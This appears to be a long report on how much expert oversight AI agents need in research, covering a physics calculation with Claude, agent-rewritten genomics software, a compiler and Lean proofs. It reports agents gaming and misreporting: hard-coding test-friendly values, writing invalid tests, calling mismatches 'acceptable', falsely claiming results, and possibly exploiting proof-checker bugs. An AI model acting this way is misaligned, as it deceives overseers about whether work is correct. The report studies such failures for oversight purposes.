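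A good example is in the draft of 22 December, *Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (Schwartz, 2025). In its abstract, Claude reported that a "direct calculation" of one property of the soft function, the non-cusp anomalous dimension, gave $12C_F + 2\beta_0$ and agreed with a consistency condition. Here $C_F$ is a constant of the strong force, and $\beta_0$ depends on the number of quark types. But at this order the soft function describes the emission of a single low-energy gluon, which the number of quark types cannot affect, so someone who knows the field can reject the result without redoing the integral. The final paper corrects it to $2(2C_F + C_A)\ln 3$, where $C_A$ is another constant of the strong force, and Claude again attributed the result to a direct calculation that agrees with the consistency condition.

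### The wrong jet functions

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which everything else depended. Schwartz did not spot it right away. He says only that Claude had copied something from a different physical system without modifying it, but comparing the draft with the final paper shows what Claude had copied.

Claude's first task was to review the earlier paper on thrust and heavy jet mass. The resulting file, Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, lists that paper's formula, with its three jet functions, among the insights relevant to the new problem. In Schwartz's December draft, Claude reused those jet functions with a constant rescaling and called this a "key simplification". Claude stated the choice openly, so this was an honest mistake.

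The definition of $C$ shows why the choice was wrong. Near the shoulder, $C \approx 3/4 + \tfrac{3}{2}\lambda_3$, so only momentum out of the plane can raise $C$ above 3/4. Suppose that one jet splits into two particles with combined mass $m$, in a direction at an angle $\phi$ to the plane, and let $Q$ be the total energy of the collision. The draft and the final paper give these contributions to $C$:

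$$\delta C_{\rm draft} = \frac{8}{3}\,\frac{m^2}{Q^2} \qquad\qquad \delta C_{\rm final} = \frac{9}{2}\,\frac{m^2}{Q^2}\,\sin^2\phi$$

According to the draft, a jet that splits within the plane pushes $C$ above 3/4, but no flat arrangement of particles can have a $C$ that high. The argument takes two lines, but someone has to think to check, and Schwartz recalls that the formula looked good and natural.

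Comparing the draft with known results did not reveal the error. Claude reported the same coefficients for the two leading terms in the draft and the final paper, and both sets matched the 1997 analysis. Claude had reviewed that analysis near the start, so it knew which numbers to reach. In the final paper, the new jet functions and the new soft function each contribute terms in $\ln 3$, which cancel in the coefficient that Claude compared. The draft omitted both contributions, so that coefficient was the same.

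At least one error survived all the checking. Schwartz's final paper, dated 7 January, attributes the effect to the part of the jet's motion that lies in the plane when deriving the $\sin^2\phi$ formula, but concludes a few lines later that splitting in the plane has no effect. The definition of $C$ confirms that conclusion, but the written argument does not support it. The error is minor because the formula is right, but it is in the derivation that Schwartz had singled out for repair.

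### Hours to find, two sentences to fix

Schwartz got Claude to fix the central formula with a two-sentence prompt, but he had to spend hours verifying the problem before he could write it. He told Claude that its "collinear sector is wrong", meaning the part about jets, and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude then corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

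The prompt was short because it contained the diagnosis. Schwartz's earlier prompts had only asked Claude to look for mistakes, and Claude had reported none. Nguyen's general request to reconsider the design had failed in the same way.

Claude also did not know which of the field's standard cross-checks to do, such as confirming that the result does not depend on an arbitrary energy scale. Once Schwartz named a check, Claude did it in about five minutes. Schwartz would expect a student who had never done it to need two weeks. Each check revealed more bugs, and getting the results right took about a week in total.

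A faster agent would therefore have saved Schwartz little time on the central formula, because the repair took almost none of his time. An agent that could find the error itself, or that laid out its assumptions so that he could find it sooner, would have helped him more. The sentence about the "key simplification" was in the draft, but the draft was 70 pages long and also contained repetitions, abandoned sections and guesses presented as derivations.

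### What three models missed together

Schwartz also had Claude write out every calculation in far more detail than the paper needed, then had GPT and Gemini check the work before he did. GPT and Claude caught each other's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral, which Claude then incorporated. Schwartz took agreement among all three models as a good sign that a result was correct.

In a few cases he still found terms that all three models had missed. He gives the example of a leftover $\log(4\pi)$. Calculations in this field produce infinite terms, which physicists subtract using a convention called MS-bar. The convention also removes certain constants that appear with the infinities, including $\log(4\pi)$. None of the models seemed to apply it correctly.

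The three models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and papers, so it is not surprising that they share some weaknesses. If their mistakes were independent, they would rarely all miss the same term. Schwartz still went through the calculations himself. He does not report how many errors the models caught or how many he found after they had agreed, so it is impossible to say how many hours the cross-checks saved him.

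### The oversight share

Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI. Assuming 40 hours a week, that is about 520 to 870 hours, so 50 to 60 hours of supervision is an oversight share of roughly 6% to 12%. This percentage is the report's estimate, not Schwartz's, and it depends heavily on the assumed 40-hour week.

| Hours per week if working alone | Total for 3 to 5 months | Oversight share |
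|---|---|---|
| 20 | 260–430 | 12–23% |
| 25–30 | 325–650 | 9–15% |
| 40 | 520–870 | 6–12% |
| 60 | 780–1,300 | 4–8% |

The second row assumes Schwartz would have worked at the pace he kept during the project, 50 to 60 hours over two weeks. This may be the fairest assumption for a professor with other duties, and it raises the share to between 9% and 15%. Schwartz also says the agent accelerated his research tenfold, which would mean a share of 10% if he meant hours. Mark Bernstein, who reviewed the account in *AI* (2026), had been estimating a threefold gain in his own work with such tools, which would mean a share of about 33%.

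The 50 to 60 hours probably include work other than checking. Schwartz spent some of the time on the prose and figure labels, and his rule was not to edit files himself, so he had to ask for every small change. He has since gone back to writing his own papers. But he had also co-written the paper the method came from, so an equally senior physicist from a neighbouring field might have needed much longer to find the wrong jet functions, or might have missed them.

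The share is also measured only against Schwartz working alone. A professor would normally give such a project to a student, and Schwartz estimates that he and a second-year student would have taken one to two years. Assuming, for illustration, that they met for an hour a week, he would have spent about 50 to 100 hours on it. On that basis, the agent saved him a year or more of waiting but perhaps very few hours of work, and a student would also have gained research training.

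### How far the case generalises

Schwartz chose the problem because he could solve it and check every step. This makes the project a good test of whether he could catch the agent's errors, but a poor guide to supervising work that an expert could not do alone. The project also succeeded. He now attempts more ambitious problems, and most of those attempts fail. The 6% to 12% figure excludes the hours spent on failures.

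Anthropic launched its science blog with this account and Mishra-Sharma's tutorial, and it had little reason to choose a project that had failed. But the account is frank about the model's faults, and a company promoting its model would be unlikely to make up a story about it faking an uncertainty band. The flattering figures, such as the tenfold acceleration and the three to five months, deserve more caution.

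Other readers have mostly endorsed the account without redoing the physics. In *The final few feet*, Duraisamy writes that colleagues in physics confirmed the work was not a toy demonstration, but does not say what they checked. *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) repeats Schwartz's comparison of the AI to a second-year student who needs close supervision.

The models have improved a great deal since then. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports on a benchmark of 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of them correctly after a single prompt. Its score first appeared to be nearly 90%, but the remaining disagreements were mostly due to errors in the physicists' answers. A current model might well avoid the wrong jet functions, or find them when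 asked, but the benchmark doesn't show whether it would, because the problems are well defined and far shorter than Schwartz's project. The results do suggest that an expert's answer is a less reliable standard than it was in December 2025.

Schwartz's later work suggests that experts may now be needed to judge what is worth calculating, a contribution that a count of caught errors would not include. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that he built after he began looking for problems suited to the models. Claude used it to find connections to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. These were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until specialists in those fields steered the work towards questions they cared about.

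By March 2026 Schwartz typically had four to five projects running at once, moving between windows to check the output and send new prompts. The December project had taken 25 to 30 hours of his time a week. At that rate, four to five projects would take 100 to 150 hours a week, so each must be getting less of his attention than the first one did. Split evenly, a 40-hour week would give each project 8 to 10 hours. A calculation that needed the same 50 to 60 hours of oversight would then take five to seven and a half weeks, unless the newer models need less checking or he checks less closely.

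## When can tests and formal proofs take the expert's place?

Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the jet functions were wrong, because he had no trusted answer to compare them with. An expert can avoid this kind of work if a machine can check the result. The expert states once what counts as correct, and the agent can then fail repeatedly without using more of the expert's time. If nobody can state it completely, the expert has to build a partial check and work out what it misses. CLAX-PT had a good reference program, but the 0.27 patch still passed every test. Recent software rewrites and computer-checked proofs show what people still had to do when the checks were stronger or weaker than CLAX-PT's.

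### Eight scientific programs

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues), a report led by OpenAI staff, presents eight accounts by people who used agents to maintain, speed up or rewrite research software, mostly for genomics. In seven of the eight projects, people concentrated on checking the agent's work.

The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates the output of a DNA sequencing machine. Andrew Ho of OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to make it faster, and the acceptance test required the output to match the old program's byte for byte. The model built its own benchmarks and made many small changes, such as writing data to disk in larger batches. GPT-5.6 made more changes in a second pass, and the two passes together cut the running time by 31%. Ho reports essentially no human involvement after the initial prompt.

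Byte-identical output is a convenient test because the old program already contains all the scientific decisions. Nobody has to judge whether the simulated errors look realistic, since they are the same as before. But all four of HI.SIM's benchmarks used the same model of sequencing errors, so a fault that appeared only with other error models could have gone undetected.

The test was looser for hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from long fragments of DNA. Suyash Shringarpure, also at OpenAI, accepted a faster version only if it matched the original on a measure of how well it ordered the fragments. GPT-5.5 first proposed changes such as cutting rounds of error correction and hard-coding sizes that suited the small test dataset. Shringarpure revised the prompt to prevent such shortcuts, and after that he needed to intervene fairly little. The best version cut the running time by 25%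 on simulated data but only 15% on real human data.

### The last tenth of a rewrite

A reference program helps less when the agent can't work out why its own program's output differs. STAR is a widely used program that matches RNA sequences to their places in the genome, but it no longer seems to be actively developed. James Ferguson and colleagues had Claude Code write a replacement in Rust, called rustar-aligner. People chose the architecture and the testing method, and the agent wrote the code.

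The agent got stuck at about 90% agreement with STAR. Several bugs overlapped, so fixing one made the test results worse, and the agent then undid the fix. The team got past this by letting the agent add debugging output to STAR itself and follow individual RNA reads through both programs until the programs diverged, and by allowing changes that temporarily lowered the score. Agreement rose above 99.8% on a test set of 10,000 yeast reads.

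The decisive help was a debugging method that a good programmer who knew little about RNA could probably have suggested, whereas Nguyen's agent had needed a fact about cosmology. The test set did not cover everything biologists use, though. When the team ran rustar-aligner inside a standard analysis pipeline, it doubled the reported average quality of the reads and dropped information that a later program needed to estimate gene expression.

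Philip Ewels of the company Seqera had a similar experience with RustQC, which combines 15 quality-control tools for RNA data in one program. The initial work took days, but matching the old tools' output took a further month under heavy supervision. An estimate of the supervision needed based on the first few days would have been far too low. The agent had nearly always identified the remaining differences, but it tended to declare them "scientifically valid" or "acceptable". Ewels checked the program by running the old and new tools on the same real data and comparing the results, rather than by reviewing the code line by line. Many problems appeared only with large datasets.

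### Plausible statistics

Economists and marketing researchers use the R package bayesm to estimate, for example, what customers value in a camera. It makes thousands of random draws from the range of plausible parameter values, so even a correct rewrite won't reproduce the old output exactly. Andrew Bai and Ho compared averages instead. The rewrite passed if every average it reported for the population satisfied

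$$\frac{|m_{\rm new}-m_{\rm old}|}{s_{\rm old}} \le 0.25$$

where $m$ is the average of the draws and $s$ is their standard deviation. GPT-5.2 rewrote the package in Rust while the engineers mostly typed "continue", and the result met this criterion. The rewrite needed fewer than five hours of engineer time, which is the only figure for human hours in the accounts that Li and colleagues collected. None of the accounts counts interventions.

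Two extensions went less well. One added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a different way of making the draws. It should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for the rest, so it scales each parameter by its variance $\sigma_i^2$. The agent's code used $1/\sigma_i^2$. In the first test models, all the parameters had roughly the same variance $\sigma^2$, and

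$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \sigma^2 \cdot \frac{1}{\sigma^4}$$

so every scale was wrong by the same factor. The algorithm adjusts its overall step size automatically, which cancelled the mistake, and the tests passed. In another model, one parameter had a range about nine times as wide as the others. The draws for it barely moved, and the run failed a standard convergence check.

A second bug biased a parameter that the comparison of averages did not include. Simulation-based calibration exposed it. This test picks a true parameter value at random, simulates data from it, runs the program on those data and records where the true value ranks among the program's draws. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct program produces evenly spread ranks, but this program's ranks clustered toward one end.

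The other extension, HART, lets preferences depend on customers' characteristics in a nonlinear way. The predictions from the agent's version correlated at 0.991 with those of the original program, but 11 of the 14 coefficients failed the 0.25 criterion. The agent had replaced a rule that adapts to each coefficient with a single fixed constant.

After corrections, the samplers passed all the checks. The five hours cover only the original rewrite, which had a complete reference. Bai and Ho don't report how long it took to diagnose the extensions. That work also requires some statistical training, since a person has to know that matching averages are not enough and which test to try next.

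### When the check is wrong

HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that researchers can test whether other software finds them. One of its audits checked the balance between the two DNA strands and, because of how it sampled the data, reported a problem that did not exist. The agents then changed the main program, which was not at fault. To anyone watching, this would have looked like a normal bug fix. The developers, at MinosAI, concluded that people need to ask whether the program or the test is at fault when a test fails. They also added several audits because a trained geneticist could recognise early output as artificial, even though it was technically valid.

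Agents can also write worthless tests. When Ferguson built a data-compression library called svb, the agent wrote tests that passed and looked plausible but were not valid. Ferguson caught the faulty methods behind them by reading the code at every iteration. His plotting library, kuva, has no reference to check against, and the agent approved charts with overlapping labels or upside-down elements. People now inspect more than 900 test plots by eye before each release. Ferguson doesn't say how long this takes, but at an assumed ten seconds per plot, each inspection would take about two and a half hours.

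These eight accounts are weak evidence about how often such problems occur. The contributors volunteered their projects and described them afterwards, and their estimates of effort were mostly impressions. Li and colleagues did not reproduce every result. All eight projects succeeded, although MHCflurry, a program for predicting immune targets, and RustQC both followed failed attempts in 2025. The contributors to HI.SIM, hifiasm and bayesm described the most hands-off supervision, and these are the three projects that had an OpenAI employee among their contributors. Their unusually good references may fully explain the difference, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in such accounts because it sells the agents.

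### A compiler written by 16 agents

A compiler translates program code into instructions for a processor. Compilers are well suited to automatic checking because any existing program can serve as a test. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler from scratch, using nearly 2,000 sessions and computing that cost $20,000. The compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build the Linux operating system kernel for three types of processor. According to Fanatical Futurist (2026), the work took two weeks.

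Nobody actively intervened while the agents wrote the C compiler. Carlini's effort went into the scaffolding, tests, environment and feedback around them (*Link*, 2026). This system used GCC, an established compiler, as an oracle, meaning a reference for correct behaviour. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* quotes Carlini's explanation that the verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

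The compiler still had limitations that Carlini couldn't fix, such as a missing component for 16-bit code. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) summarises a later expert review by Chris Lattner, who created several well-known programming tools. Lattner was generally impressed, but thought that design and stewardship matter more as AI takes over implementation. Tests can establish that a compiler builds Linux, but they provide little evidence about whether other people could maintain it.

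A strong reference can also let a scientist supervise work outside their subfield, as CLASS did for Mishra-Sharma. An outsider can see from the comparison that a number is wrong but may not know why. In *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that models can get stuck on problems that a specialist would find trivial. An outsider then has to wait for the agent to solve the problem itself, so the reference may save expert hours but use more agent time.

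### Two formal proofs

In mathematics, a machine can check every step of a proof. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs in enough detail that a small core program, the kernel, can verify them. Agents can write millions of lines that no person reads, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n > 2$. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. Anthropic's log shows about 2,100 theorems by the second day, far more than a person could have reviewed. According to Anthropic, the only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority".

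These messages were only a small part of the human contribution. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it switched to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had built with three colleagues (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me maps which theorems depend on which, so that people and agents can work on separate pieces in parallel. The agents also followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof that mathematicians had already published. Anthropic does not say how many hours Peng spent.

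The second project, formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, had a larger human team. The classification lists all the building blocks of finite groups, the objects mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. Huxiu (2026) reports that the system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

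*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 contributors, eight of them credited for mathematics. If all eight had worked eight hours on each of the 24 days, they would have spent about 1,500 hours. This is a ceiling calculated from the list of names, not a figure from Axiom, and the real number may be far lower. It excludes any time spent beforehand on the blueprint the agents received at the start.

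The agents had to depart from the published proof in 34 noteworthy places. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 argument is false, and that the gap was closed with a new theorem, in collaboration with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon. The kernel can show that a step doesn't follow, but somebody has to find another argument, and here that involved two specialists in the field.

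FormaTheoria, a system from a team led by Tsinghua University, pauses when it finds doubtful material and passes the question to a person, as Han Yangmei reported in *China Science Daily* (2026). In about seven months, it formalised four theorems on the way to the classification. Its longest single run lasted 9.17 days.

### Does the theorem say what it should?

Lean checks the proof of whatever statement somebody wrote down, which may not be the one they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives the example of stating Fermat's Last Theorem as "for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, $a^n + b^n \ne c^n$". This looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

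People would notice that mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone accidentally wrote a statement that covered only $n = 4$, it would be true and much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

For Fermat's theorem, this check took almost no work. Mathlib, the Lean community's main library, already contained a statement of the theorem, and a tool called comparator confirmed that the agents had proved that statement. According to Reservoir, the directory of Lean packages, comparator also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the kernel accepts it. The first Lean proof of the odd-order theorem, one part of the classification, had a similar advantage because, according to Reservoir, a benchmark contained a statement of the theorem written independently of the project.

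Somebody also has to run the check. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, but his computer quickly ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He would not comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, so he borrowed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and it compiled there.

The classification is much harder to state. It depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups. These definitions are in Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, though according to Reservoir, people control the roadmaps that direct its contents. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. If a mathematician who knew Lean could check 100 lines an hour, which is only a guess, checking all the definitions would take about 56 hours. That is about as long as Schwartz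 spent on a single calculation, and very little time for a proof of 43.1 million lines.

Buzzard considers the proof the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense because the theorem says that the list of groups is complete. If the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, accidentally described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and the agents could not have proved it. But a definition that let in too many groups would not make the theorem false, so a careful human reading would still help.

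Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the theorem in the paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and by Buzzard's count 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, the paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with Lean code whose main theorem is Corollary 5.4. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume that the code states the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

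Better links between code and its source text make the two quicker to compare. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes a library of about 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work in algebraic geometry. Each Lean declaration has a tag that leads to the corresponding passage, so a mathematician can compare them without searching for the original.

### Bugs in the proof checker

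All of this depends on the kernel working correctly. In July 2026 people found two bugs that could make it accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin discovered the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit that bug, and according to the Lean (2026) release notes, it did not affect comparator.

The second bug was worse, and worked even against comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within about an hour, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But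 according to Lean's notes, nanoda had a different one, and Kumar showed how one proof could exploit both.

An agent would be unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an agent that tries everything to get a proof accepted might find one, which would be misconduct in the sense used earlier. A bogus proof of something mathematicians already believe might escape the immediate scrutiny that a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts. Running a second checker is a sensible precaution because it takes computing time but hardly any expert time. Both large proofs came after the two fixes.

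### The projects compared

The table starts with the projects whose results a machine could check most completely. "No data" means that the published account gives no figure.

| Project | Main check | Duration | Recorded human role | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Lean proof; statement matched to Mathlib's | 11 days | One researcher's occasional instructions; platform built beforehand | No data |
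| Classification of finite simple groups | Lean proof; 5,600 lines of definitions behind the statement | 24 days | 31 contributors; outside group theorists consulted | No data (ceiling of about 1,500 for the eight mathematicians) |
| HI.SIM | Byte-identical output | No data | Initial prompt | No data (close to none) |
| cyvcf2 (build system) | Existing test suite | No data | Choosing between two versions; code review | No data |
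| MHCflurry | Same predictions within small tolerances | About 7 weeks | Acceptance criteria; repeated questioning of the agents | No data |
| Boltzmann solver | Comparison with CLASS | A few days | Plan and accuracy target; occasional checks by an outsider to the subfield | No data |
| C compiler | Test programs; GCC as oracle | About 2 weeks | Design of tests and working environment | No data |
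| RustQC | Comparison with 15 older tools | Days, then a further month | Test system; heavy oversight in the last month | No data |
| rustar-aligner | Comparison with STAR | No data | Architecture; debugging strategy | No data |
| hifiasm | Fragment-ordering measure | No data | Benchmarks; revised prompts | No data |
| bayesm, original rewrite | Agreement of averages | No data | Mostly "continue"; some redirection | Under 5 |
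| bayesm, extensions | Averages, convergence and calibration tests | No data | Not described separately | No data |
| HelixForge | Matched comparisons and audits | About a month | Order of work; review at each checkpoint; judging realism | No data |
| svb | Compatibility tests | No data | Reading the code at every iteration | No data |
| kuva | Unit tests and visual inspection | No data | Looking at more than 900 plots | No data |

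## Which errors need a domain expert, and how reliably do reviewers catch them?

In several of these projects, a person found an error that the automatic checks had missed, but finding it did not always require knowledge of the subject. Ferguson found the invalid compression tests by reading the code, whereas it took a geneticist to see that HelixForge's early output looked artificial. It therefore helps to sort errors by the least specialized check that would reveal them: an automatic test, review by a careful generalist, or review by a domain expert. A generalist here is someone who reads code and statistics well but has no research-level knowledge of the subject.

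### Errors that do not need an expert

An automatic test is enough if somebody has the right answer or a quick way to compute it. In an extreme example from *AI Cosplaying as Astrophysicists* (2026), an agent playing an overtrusting researcher had to calculate a black hole's Eddington ratio, which compares its brightness with the level at which the pressure of its light would balance its gravity. The agent answered 560 and noted that it had confirmed the formula and the units, but the correct value was about 0.5. An astronomer would see immediately that 560 is absurd, but a short script that repeats the arithmetic would find the error without taking up an astronomer's time.

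In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an agent system for cosmology, on 14 short calculations with CAMB, a Boltzmann solver similar to CLASS. Without CAMB's documentation, about 47% of runs had reasonably accurate settings but produced a badly wrong curve. With the documentation, the average score rose from 0.15 to 0.85 out of 1, but the agent still failed two tasks almost every time. In one, most runs left out a setting that controls how CAMB scales its output, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

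A comparison with reference curves exposed these failures, which Rawat and Flek call silent, so catching them requires an oracle test rather than an astrophysicist. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model, so the error rates are out of date.

People can catch some errors without being specialists. Anyone who reads the settings can notice a sample limit of 20 where the plan says 2,000. Comparing repeated runs can also reveal a problem. Rawat and Flek also ran CMBAgent five times on each of four longer research problems. One problem asked for the mass of the dark matter halo around the galaxy NGC 3198, and the highest answer was about 800 times the lowest. None of the runs added a caveat to its estimate, but a supervisor can see the disagreement without knowing anything about galaxies.

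A generalist can also catch some misconduct by comparing an agent's report with its log. In *ReplicationBench* (2025), agents tried to reproduce astrophysics papers, and experts read the records of their attempts. Some agents falsely claimed to have obtained results by "visual inspection". Others gave up early and wrongly blamed a lack of computing power.

### Errors that experts notice

Physics has the best collection of errors that remain after these checks. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 tasks that 42 physicists helped build from their own research. For each task, an agent must produce numerical results and a scientific paper. Automatic tests check the numbers, then an AI reviewer grades the work against criteria that the physicist wrote, some of which the work must meet to pass.

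GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times, making 168 runs. It passed all the numerical tests in 65 runs (38.7%), but also met the essential criteria in only 33 (19.6%). About half of the runs that passed the numerical tests therefore failed a criterion that an expert considered essential. Not all of these failures are scientific errors, because some criteria concern the write-up. The criteria can also be too strict. The physicists supplied their own papers or reports for 33 of the tasks, and in three cases this material also failed an essential criterion.

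Physicists also read all 168 runs and recorded what went wrong. Their notes and the earlier cases suggest five kinds of error for which an expert is hard to replace.

An agent can choose the wrong frame for a problem and then work competently within it. Nguyen's agent did this for 33 sessions, and Schwartz's did it with the jet functions. One benchmark task involves a twisted slinky, whose sideways motion and twisting affect each other. In all three runs, the agent treated the spring as a single object instead of analysing the motion of its coils, so it could describe the overall trends but not explain why the two motions are linked. Repeating the run doesn't help because every run makes the same choice. The reviewer has to know that the problem needs a different frame.

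A result can also be right for the wrong reason, as with the 0.27 patch. In another benchmark task, agents wrote a program to measure the scale of the baryon acoustic oscillations, the wiggles that CLAX-PT has to predict. The program returned a precise value even when the spectrum had no wiggles, so a precise answer from it is no evidence that it has found any. In a task about layered materials, the agents passed every numerical test, but mostly by using a symmetry argument that was too specialised for the class of models in question and might fail on the next material.

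Omitted standard checks are hard to spot because the output contains no visible mistake. Schwartz had to name the cross-checks of his field before Claude did them. In two benchmark tasks with a simulated laboratory device that controls individual atoms, agents skipped the calibration. *ReplicationBench* also reports that agents left out necessary steps that require more advanced domain knowledge. These errors are probably the easiest to hand over to a generalist, since an expert can write down the checks once and someone else can confirm that the agent did them.

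In an overclaimed interpretation, the calculation may be fine, but the conclusion goes further than the data allow. Another of the longer problems that Rawat and Flek set was to fit a model of the expanding universe to observations of exploding stars called supernovae. The model has two unknowns, the present expansion rate $H_0$ and the share of dark energy $\Omega_\Lambda$. A supernova's apparent brightness $m$ depends on its true brightness $M$ and its distance, and the distance is proportional to $1/H_0$. This gives

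$$m(z) = 5\log_{10} D(z,\Omega_\Lambda) + \left[M - 5\log_{10} H_0 + \text{constant}\right]$$

where $z$ is the redshift and $D$ describes how distance grows with it. $H_0$ and $M$ appear only together, inside the bracket. A higher expansion rate and a different true brightness can therefore produce exactly the same data, and nobody can measure $H_0$ this way without independent knowledge of $M$.

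The agent's values for $\Omega_\Lambda$ were very accurate, but it also presented a meaningless value for $H_0$ as a genuine measurement. Rawat and Flek call the $H_0$ fit an unauthorised addition, which is unfair because their prompt asked for it. The agent's fault was that it reported both parameters in the same format without a warning, so a client who knew no cosmology would have had no indication that the $H_0$ value was meaningless.

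Finally, a result can be statistically sound and still have no scientific meaning. The research institute Ai2 worked with cancer researchers at Providence, a hospital group, on AutoDiscovery, a system that proposes hypotheses from data. Ai2's *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026) reports that some of the hypotheses looked surprising statistically but made little biological or clinical sense. The system became much more useful once the cancer researchers contributed their knowledge. Ai2 gives no numbers, so we don't know how many hypotheses they had to reject for each one worth pursuing.

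### Expert grading of Kosmos

The sorting implies that agents' interpretations should need more expert attention than their calculations. Some evidence from biology and materials science supports this. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that analyses a dataset and reads papers for up to 12 hours before writing up its findings. Edison Scientific, the company that developed it, took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or citations behind the statements.

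| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Accurate | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Repeated the analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | Searched for support in published papers | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | Judged whether the inference was reasonable | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Mitchener and colleagues report the percentages. The counts were inferred by finding whole numbers that fit all four percentages. If the counts are right, synthesis accounted for less than a fifth of the statements but 8 of the 21 errors. With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy for synthesis could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Results for a system from November 2025 also may not apply to current ones.

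The published examples of refuted statements from Kosmos show that corrections can require different kinds of expertise. In a study of cooled mice, Kosmos reported a strong correlation between two substances in the brain. A scientist who repeated the analysis found that the real correlation was weak and that Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. Any competent statistician could have found this mistake. Kosmos also wrote that the molecule carnosine has specialised roles at the cell membrane. The scientist doubted this partly because carnosine dissolves in water, an objection that requires some knowledge of chemistry.

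In the synthesis example, polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane lipids in the cooled mice and 30.0% in mice that had received the same brain stimulation but stayed warm. Kosmos interpreted the difference as a possible way of protecting membranes in the cold. The scientist objected that the untreated mice, at 30.6%, fell between the two groups, and that the change might be too small to affect a membrane. A generalist could make the first objection by looking at the numbers, but judging whether a one-point difference would affect a membrane takes a biologist.

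An average Kosmos report contains three or four discoveries with 25 claims each. At 79.4% accuracy, about 15 to 21 of those 75 to 100 claims would be wrong, and the reader would not know which. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, novel and significant, and that scientists need a lot of time to find the valuable discoveries.

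### Where reviews of code go wrong

Reviewers can miss errors that they have the knowledge to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code passed the provided checks but contained a silent defect. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. To find the defects, they needed to know Python and read the code carefully, but they didn't need scientific knowledge.

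Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results (39%). The researchers traced how far each review got.

| Where the review ended | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Did generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
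| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

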